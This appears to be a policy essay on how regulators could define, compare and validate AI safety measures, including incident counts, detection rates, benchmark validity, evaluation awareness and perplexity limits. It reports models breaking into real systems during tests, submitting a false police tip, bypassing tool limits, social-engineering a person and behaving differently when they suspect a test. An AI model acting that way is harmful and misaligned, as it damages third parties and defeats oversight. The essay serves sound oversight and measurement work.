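1. The number of incidents in which a model evaded or tried to evade the company's controls, by severity and including harmless ones, together with the amount of AI activity that the company monitored. These events are real behaviour, and they are probably common enough to show a trend. The activity figure guards against rewarding a company for not looking.
2. For each of those incidents, the time from its start to its detection and from detection until someone stopped it. The same records supply both times, and a long delay would expose weak monitoring that a low incident count might conceal.
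3. The share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviewed, with the number of defects that a second reviewer finds in a random sample. The share is cheap to produce, and the sample makes it harder to meet the requirement with careless approvals.
4. The division of compute among training, experiments, internal inference, customer service and safety monitoring, which companies would file confidentially. They already track most of it, and it is the most practical sign of how quickly AI is taking over research.
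5. Scores on a few tests of dangerous capability for the most capable model in internal use, even if the public has no access to it. Only this item gives warning before a model has done anything wrong, and the regulator should be free to replace a test once models have saturated it.

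## Defining a measure so that developers count the same thing

The first item on that list counts incidents in which a model evaded or tried to evade the company's controls. Companies could disagree in good faith about whether this includes one of the best-known incidents of 2026. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the model's instructions barred steps such as logging in, but not submitting forms. The model therefore arguably did not evade any controls.

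To get comparable counts, a regulator has to settle ten things in writing. The sample wording below is an illustration for this one measure.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A model enters an outside computer system without permission, submits false information to one, or gets around a technical restriction, or tries to do any of these. Each task in which this happens counts once. |
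| Severity | Level 1: the attempt failed. Level 2: it succeeded but did no damage and exposed no private data. Level 3: it did damage or exposed private data. Level 4: it led to death, serious injury or major disruption. |
| Exposure | The number of tasks in which a model could run commands or reach a network. |
| Period | The calendar quarter in which the incident began. Developers correct earlier quarters when they find old incidents. |
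| Models and uses | All the developer's models, released or not, in training, testing, internal work and customer use, including tests that partners run. |
| Test conditions | For an incident during a test: the prompt, tools, network access and safeguards. |
| Exclusions | Attacks on real targets that a user deliberately ordered, and actions that stayed inside a sealed test designed to invite them. |
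| Detection coverage | The share of tasks that the developer monitored, and how it chose them. |
| Detection rate | The share of incidents in monitored tasks that the monitoring caught, and how the developer estimated it. |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for the estimated incident rate. |

### What counts as one incident

The description of the event needs to be broad enough to cover the ways models have actually misbehaved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of misbehavior on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. The sample wording covers most of these cases. It is better to count the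 link-shortening at a low severity level than to leave it out because it may seem trivial.

Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins is harder. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. A company could count that as one incident or 20. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the treatment of repeated failures as an unsettled question.

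The same problem affects more serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The company counted three incidents, but they involved six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. In one of the other incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

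Counting by task gives six. The advantage is that the regulator can divide this count by the total number of tasks, so the numerator and denominator use the same unit. However, a single attack by a swarm of agents could add hundreds to the count, so developers should also state how many separate episodes the tasks belong to.

The count should also include failed attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they run. If a definition covered only completed actions, the count would fall after a company installed such a system, even if its models tried to escape as often as before. The lower count would reflect better containment, but a regulator would also want to know that the models' behavior had not improved.

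The sample scale separates the two, with the tip at level 2 and the break-ins at level 3, but severity levels depend partly on luck and on other people's defences. Anthropic said that the October cases had minimal real-world impact. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Philadelphia's police replied that their own safeguards had limited the impact and that this did not make the episode less serious (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). A short description of what could have happened without the spam filter would help a regulator more than a second numerical rating, which would be based on guesswork.

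### How much activity, when, and by which models

Anthropic's break-ins also show how much an incident rate depends on the choice of exposure. The company found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That is about 21 incidents per million runs, or 43 per million if each of the six runs involved counts as a separate incident.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later found a fourth incident and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did). The search was deliberately broad, including many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 0.008 per million, more than 2,000 times lower than the first figure, although the models' behavior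 had not changed.

The larger denominator is misleading because an incident of this kind needs a route to the internet, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of one. A regulator should therefore exclude activity without such a route from the exposure figure. Tasks also vary in length from a minute to a day, so a company that splits long jobs into many short tasks will appear to have a lower incident rate. Reporting the total running time alongside the number of tasks would reveal this.

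The period matters because companies often discover incidents late. The fourth break-in took place in January 2026, and Anthropic identified the transcripts in August. The false police tip dates from 18 July, but the company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. If one developer assigns incidents to the quarter in which they began and another to the quarter in which it reported them, their quarterly figures are not comparable.

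Counting incidents by the date they began shows the trend more accurately, but old figures must be revised as more incidents are found. The revisions could be large. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an article that applies criminology to AI incidents, quotes OpenAI as stating that its review of agent activity logs will take months. The most recent quarter will nearly always look better than it was, so a regulator should mark it as provisional.

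The definition must also specify which models and uses it covers. One of the three models in Anthropic's July report was an internal research model, so a count limited to released products would have omitted it. A count limited to the developer's own premises might have omitted all of the break-ins, because an outside company had built the test environments.

### Test conditions and exclusions

When a figure comes from a test, readers need to know how the test was run. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company uses to prevent misuse of its released products. Anthropic states that those safeguards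 would have blocked the behaviour. The tests are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a customer could get them to do.

A developer's count can also depend on the instructions it gives the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions online during its hacking tests. The institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A developer that forbade internet use in its prompt might record fewer such actions from the same model.

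A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that breaks into a practice system in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so one developer could report 10% and another 65% for equally capable models. STREAM, a standard that researchers published in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists such details to include in a report, among them the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the methods testers used to draw out the model's best performance. A requirement to report hacking scores would need to cover the same details, along with the tools available to the model and the number of attempts at each task.

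The measure needs exclusions because a developer that tests its models aggressively will provoke more bad behaviour than one that doesn't, and should not look worse for it. But the exclusions need narrow wording. The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests in which the model was asked to hack something, so excluding all tests would remove every break-in from the count. The sample wording excludes only actions that stayed inside a sealed test.

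Some exclusions also require judgement. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm to which the model did not materially contribute (Goodwin, 2025), and two companies may judge material contribution differently. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking each developer how many events it excluded and why.

### Estimating what the monitoring missed

A company can miss an incident because nobody monitored the activity, which is a problem of detection coverage, or because the monitoring failed to recognise the incident, which is a problem of detection rate. Recent disclosures suggest that both problems are common. Lemieux and Abouzeid write, citing OpenAI's misalignment reports, that the company's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed.

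Lemieux and Abouzeid also note that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four break-ins. According to Anthropic's account, the scan had a gap in coverage because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a whole set of them. A better detector would still have missed the break-in, because it would not have been run on those transcripts.

Estimating the detection rate is harder, since a company does not know how many incidents it missed. It can plant staged incidents in its logs and record how many its monitoring finds. Anthropic's wider scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors,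 reported 38.3% of incidents.

With both figures, a regulator can estimate the true number:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ (detection coverage × detection rate)

Suppose developers A and B each run 4 million agent tasks in a quarter. A monitors a random 20% of its tasks and catches 60% of the incidents in that sample. B monitors all of its tasks and catches 80% of the incidents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
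|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 40 |
| Detection coverage | 20% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% |
| Estimated incidents | 12 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6) = 100 | 40 ÷ (1 × 0.8) = 50 |
| Estimated rate per million tasks | 25 | 12.5 |
| 95% interval per million tasks | 13 to 44 | 9 to 17 |

B reports more than three times as many incidents as A but has half A's estimated rate. If a regulator published only the top row, B would look worse than A, even though B has better monitoring and probably safer models.

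The estimate assumes that both companies use the same definitions of an incident and a task, that every reported incident is genuine, and that incidents occur independently. It also assumes that A chose its 20% at random. If A had monitored its riskiest tasks, and all its incidents occurred among them, the true total would be about 20. A's rate would then be 5 per million, lower than B's.

Coverage gaps are often far from random. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers meant to prevent help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. Classifier alerts on other users' traffic would have been a poor guide to what happened on those platforms.

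The estimates also depend on the detection rates. Even if A's monitoring caught every incident in its sample, A's estimate would be 60, still more than B's 50. But if B's monitoring caught only 40% of incidents instead of 80%, B's estimate would rise to 100, the same as A's original estimate.

The intervals allow for chance variation in the number of incidents found. Because they overlap, the figures suggest that A has the higher rate but don't establish it. The intervals also treat the detection rates as exact, although these are always estimates. If A got 60% by catching 12 of 20 planted incidents, the real rate could plausibly be about 40% to 80%, which alone would put the estimate between 75 and 150. Planted incidents may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case both companies' estimates are too low.

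### What zero incidents can show

The formula doesn't help when a developer finds no incidents, because zero divided by any coverage is zero. A regulator can instead calculate the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incidents in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of roughly 3 ÷ n.

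A developer that runs 3,000 trials without an incident can rule out a rate above about 0.1%. Over 4 million tasks, a rate of 0.1% would mean 4,000 incidents, 40 times the estimate for Developer A. To show with the same confidence that its rate is no higher than B's, the developer would need about 240,000 trials without an incident. If its monitoring catches only 60% of incidents, the upper limit from 3,000 trials rises to about 0.17%. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use.

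### Which incidents the legal definitions cover

California's SB 53 shows how much the definition of an event can affect the count. Most of its categories of critical safety incident include only events that have already harmed someone. Amendments to the bill narrowed some of the categories, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

The exception is a model's deception of its developer, which counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The table applies the definition to three disclosed incidents: Anthropic's break-ins, the false police tip, and the most serious case from the British institute's tests. The broadcaster KRDO reported that in the British case an agent used social engineering on a real person whose approval it was seeking, and that there was no evidence of real-world harm.

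| SB 53 category | Anthropic's break-ins | British institute's test | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, tampering with or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No: private data exposed, but no reports of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage | No | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No: nobody hurt | No: nobody hurt | No: nobody hurt |
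| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | No: Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape | No: the agent deceived a member of the public | No: the false information went to the police |

None of the three appears to qualify. The definition also applies only to frontier models, so a developer would not have to report the same behaviour by a model below the act's compute threshold. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly conclude that nearly all the incidents they collected from 2026 appear to fall outside the act as written. They leave the final answer to a separate legal analysis, and a court could read some of the terms more broadly. But if they are right, California's yearly summary could show no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems, even if every developer reported honestly.

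Other definitions would give different totals. The EU's AI Act counts serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights obligations, so the exposure of private data in Anthropic's break-ins might qualify, while the police tip probably would not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts harm to property or communities even if it is not serious. Its incident monitor lists the break-ins in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), although the entry is not an official OECD view. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harm, so it might include the tip.

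American federal officials have asked for much more than California does. After the October disclosures, a Federal Trade Commission spokesman demanded that companies immediately disclose "incidents involving their models", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). That phrase could cover anything from a break-in to a shortened link, so two companies trying to comply could submit very different lists.

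California's November proposal to make companies report any loss of control, even a harmless one, would cover many more events than SB 53 does, but it would still need to define control. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that people had left open by mistake, and the company called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. Under a loosely worded rule, a developer could argue that it had lost control of a test environment but not of a model, and report nothing.

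## Testing whether a safety measure is valid

Developers can all follow the same definition exactly and still report figures that have little to do with safety. For example, a regulator might require every company to report what percentage of 500 fixed harmful requests its model refuses. The percentages would be comparable, but a model trained on those requests could refuse all 500 and still help anyone who rephrased one. Someone therefore has to check the measure's validity, which is how well it reflects what people say it measures and supports the conclusions they draw from it.

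Psychologists developed many of the methods for testing whether a measure is valid, since they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies their vocabulary to benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare language models. A reviewer can turn the main ideas into five questions.

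| Question | Technical name | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measure cover the whole risk it names? | Content validity | Specialists list the parts of the risk, and the test has tasks for each | An important part has no tasks |
| Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Convergent validity | Models come out in much the same order on tests that different teams built | The orders are unrelated or reversed |
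| Is it distinct from general capability? | Discriminant validity | Scores change with safety work even when capability stays the same | A reader could predict the score from a reasoning test |
| Does it predict behaviour in real use? | Predictive validity | Models that do worse on the test later cause more incidents per task | Test scores and later incidents are unrelated |
| Does it give the same result when repeated? | Reliability | A second run, or a second team, gets nearly the same figure | The figure changes with the wording, the grader or chance |

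A measure can pass on reliability and fail on everything else, as training compute does when anyone treats it as a sign of safety.

### Covering the whole risk

A reviewer can check coverage without running a model. For a figure on deception, the reviewer would list the forms that matter, such as lying to users, hiding actions from the developer and faking test results, and look for tasks that test each one. A test of factual questions covers only lying to users, and does so poorly because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake.

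Benchmark designers often validate their benchmarks incompletely. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because people disagree about the meaning of qualities such as "harmlessness". In 61% of cases, the phenomenon being measured had several components, which makes a single total hard to interpret. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended.

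These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out tests that companies build and never submit to a conference, and many of the results in system cards come from such tests. These tests could be better than the academic ones, but a regulator shouldn't assume so.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the definition. About one paper in eight relied entirely on data that was easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. Safety tests can have the same weakness. Designers who collect harmful requests from public forums will mostly get attacks that developers have already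 seen and blocked.

A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid. But models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. A regulator can check for this by keeping some questions secret and comparing scores on the secret and public ones. A measure with a large gap between the two scores would fail the validity test.

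### Agreement between tests

If two teams independently build tests of the same risk, the models that do well on one should generally do well on the other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

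Capability benchmarks in the same group agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks in the same group was frequently close to zero or negative. Current American laws allow a company to choose its own bias test, so it could look better or worse than its competitors depending on which test it chooses.

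Weak agreement doesn't prove that any of these tests is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several parts that don't vary together. Doctors score newborn babies by adding up five signs, some of which need not be correlated, and the total is still useful. If two bias tests disagree, a reviewer should ask what each one covers. If one covers hiring decisions and the other offensive jokes, the regulator probably needs both figures, reported under separate names.

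Strong agreement between benchmarks can also mislead, because it may reflect how they are scored more than what they measure. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that having the same scoring format carried about twice the weight of having the same concept in predicting agreement (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to whether a language model had graded the answers, its weight rose to 0.526 and the concept no longer helped to explain agreement. Two refusal tests might therefore agree mainly because the same kind of AI grader marked them. To rule this out, a regulator could have people grade a sample of the answers and check whether the models still rank in the same order.

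### Telling safety from capability

A safety score may rise simply because models become more capable. In 2024, Ren and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, a study named for the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. According to Desai and colleagues, the study found that many safety benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same order as a general capability score did. Desai and colleagues later examined many more concepts separately.

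The newer results agree with the earlier ones for part of the field. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. That is no better than a positive correlation for this purpose, because a reader could still use capability to predict much of the ranking without knowing anything about the developers' safety work. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

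BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies report with a new commercial model, so readers may mistake better reasoning for greater fairness.

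Some tests, including OR-Bench, pass this check. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, and its scores were much more closely related to scores on other over-refusal tests than to scores on any kind of capability test. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A regulator who asks for a refusal rate should also ask for the over-refusal rate, because a useless model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

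A correlation with capability shouldn't by itself disqualify a safety measure, because more capable models are sometimes safer. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes when it gives medical advice, for example, and a good measure should reflect that. A regulator can estimate how much of a change in the safety score capability would explain. Suppose that across past models, each 10-point gain on a capability test came with a 6-point gain on a safety test. If a new model gains 20 points on capability and 13 on safety, capability would account for 12 of the 13 points, leaving 1 that might reflect safety work. The developer could still report the 13-point gain, but it would have little basis for attributing all of it to safety work.

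### Repeating the measurement

Test scores vary by chance. If a model refuses 90% of 200 harmful requests, that score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If its successor refuses 93%, the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical comparisons, so readers of most benchmark tables can't tell a real improvement from noise.

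Adding questions to a test improves the measurement, but not if the questions are too easy. METR, a research group in California, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a law had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, nobody could have determined from this estimate whether the model needed them. METR's staff openly described the measurement as extremely noisy. A regulator should require the same openness from developers, because the 12-hour figure on its own looks much more exact than it is.

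The result can also depend on who runs the test. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with earlier ones from HELM, a large benchmarking project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others. On those four, models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, and HELM had shown them worked examples but Desai and colleagues had not. So a seemingly small difference in prompting can change much of the ranking. Even the 0.74 is weaker evidence than it seems, because only three models appeared in both datasets. With three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5.

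Graders need testing as well. When Britain's AI Security Institute built an automated monitor to detect models cheating on its tests, it checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It still treats the resulting figures as a lower bound. The institute also describes a hacking test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. A score of zero on that test would have been repeatable, but it would have reflected the setup error rather than the model's hacking ability.

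### From the test to real use

Even a repeatable test with good coverage is of limited use if models behave differently outside it. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the papers compared the test with a more realistic setting. Lee notes that much of the work people do is open-ended, with goals that change along the way and no agreed way to judge the result. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far rising test scores translate into faster AI research.

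A regulator could check predictive validity directly by recording each model's test result before release and comparing it with the incident rate afterwards. With three models, even a worthless test has a one-in-six chance of putting them in the right order. With five, the chance falls to one in 120. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a trial would need to run through several releases to show much, and the regulator would have to adjust the incident rates for differences in monitoring.

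The July 2026 incident in AISI's hacking tests provided a smaller but unusually direct comparison. Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%). In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on.

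AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model again attacked frequently and again reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. This is encouraging for testing because the simulation reproduced a failure that had reached outsiders. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and a regulator needs tests that reveal a failure before it happens.

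The same investigation is evidence against a simpler measure, a questionnaire about what a model considers harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so its answers to such a questionnaire would have predicted its behavior poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less marked results in models from other companies.

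### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, threatens predictive validity because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. Older safety industries rarely faced this problem, since equipment such as a pressure valve behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

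Now imagine a developer that runs 1,000 staged tasks and sees no misbehaviour. Taken at face value, this rules out a misbehaviour rate above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion. The upper limit from those 40 is

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

so the same experiment is compatible with misbehaviour in one unsuspecting run out of 14. To get back to 0.3%, the developer would need 1,000 runs free of suspicion, and at this rate that means 25,000 runs in all. Even then, the unsuspecting runs may not be typical. They could be the dullest tasks, with the least temptation to misbehave.

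The 7% limit is deliberately pessimistic because it discards every run in which the model wondered whether it was in a test, even if it then did what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic audits its models with tools that read their internal states, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If 43% of the 1,000 clean runs were affected in this way, the limit calculated from the other 570 would be about 0.5%.

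A regulator could thus arrive at 0.3%, 0.5% or 7% from the same clean result, depending on which runs it counts. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems right, and that estimate is what a regulator most needs. A developer could produce it by running the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the model misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 runs of the obvious version and in 60 of 1,000 runs of the other, the result from the obvious version would understate the problem by a factor of about three.

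Without such an estimate, experts can disagree about what the same results mean. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested on the scenario from the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or the newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A regulator tracking the misbehaviour rate across releases would record a fall in either case.

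Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their case is strong because Mythos 5 also concluded that real targets were simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of safety. Under a reporting rule, developers should therefore never exclude misbehaviour from their totals on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

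Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. They can build a task from records of real work, with genuine files and plausible delays, so that fewer details reveal that it is a test. But realism can be dangerous. AISI's hacking test was realistic partly because it had a live internet connection, and that connection also led to harm to strangers in nine runs. The institute no longer allows live internet access by default. A sealed copy of the internet is safer, but a capable model may notice that it is a copy.

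Developers can also review a random sample of customers' and employees' real sessions for the behaviours that the staged tests look for. Most of these sessions are not tests, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less. However, the evidence comes only after the model is in use, serious misbehaviour is rare enough that measuring it takes very large samples, and companies have to protect their customers' privacy. These reviews are therefore better for checking staged tests than for replacing them. If staged tests suggested a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a careful review of real sessions found 1 in 100, the regulator would know not to rely on the staged figure.

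All of these methods depend on being able to tell what a model is thinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's warning, found that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. As models write down less of their reasoning or get better at controlling it, the absence of visible suspicion will become weaker evidence that a model wasn't suspicious.

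### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This measure avoids evaluation awareness almost entirely. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

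To calculate perplexity, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

and lower is better. OpenAI's figures, measured on its own internal code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

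One advantage of the proposal is that researchers tracked perplexity from GPT-3 through GPT-4, while benchmarks that were hard for GPT-3 became largely useless. Another is that perplexity measures what training achieved, whereas the thresholds in current law measure the compute used. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, the compute figure halves but the model's perplexity stays the same.

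Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

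The two companies disagree less about coverage than it may appear. Perplexity measures the base model produced by pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason step by step drastically increases its abilities without reducing its perplexity. Perplexity therefore necessarily leaves out a large part of capability, but Pachocki answers that surprising new abilities come from the base model.

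Comparing perplexity with another measure shows how much it misses. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the task length that OpenAI's models could handle rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, by Lee's figures. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that ninetyfold increase. Both measures have improved quickly since 2026, so they sometimes agree, but a regulator can't know in advance when they will.

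Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning follows from the same gap. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could stop improving its base model and use the computing power for reinforcement learning. Its models would become more capable while its reported perplexity stayed the same. Testing specialists count such side effects as part of validity, because a measure may stop being accurate once a limit is based on it. A limit would also reverse the usual incentive, because companies would benefit if their models appeared worse at predicting text.

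The measure is reliable within one company if the text and method stay the same, but comparisons between companies are unreliable, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,000,000 tokens and has an average log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total of 800,000. Another company's model might divide the same passage into 800,000 longer tokens. If it predicted the passage equally well, it would score 1.00, slightly worse than GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's series. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this, but models trained on similar text would still have an advantage, and OpenAI's code is unlikely to be a fair test for anyone else's model. Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is a problem and hopes that companies will find a way around it.

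Prediction is the weakest part of the case so far. OpenAI matched perplexity levels to abilities after the abilities had appeared, and Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand what would emerge at which level. The post's one forecast is that further transformative abilities should appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but it doesn't say which ones, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. Before its next model reaches that range, OpenAI could give a regulator the scores it expects on a few specific tests. If the actual scores were close to those predictions, that would be some reason to tie a limit to perplexity, at least alongside a measure of what reinforcement learning adds.

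## Judging whether a safety measure is useful

A valid measure may still not be worth collecting, because sometimes nobody can act on the result. California's yearly summary of safety incidents, due from 2027, will combine all developers' reports and leave out their names, so even an accurate total couldn't help a hospital choose between two models. Before requiring a figure, a regulator can write down how it would respond to a high result and to a low one. If the responses are the same, the figure isn't worth collecting.

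A company can also publish a figure too late for it to be useful. If it waits until April to publish the previous calendar year's failure rate, most customers may already have moved to a newer model.

A measure may also be of little use because every company gets the same result. When Los Angeles County restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998, 58% had an A, and by 2003 the share had reached 83%, according to the Transparency Policy Project. NBC 7 San Diego later put it at 96.4%. When nearly every restaurant has an A, diners can learn almost nothing from the grade about which one is cleaner. Finally, a figure may cost more to produce than it is worth in better decisions.

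### Two lists of criteria

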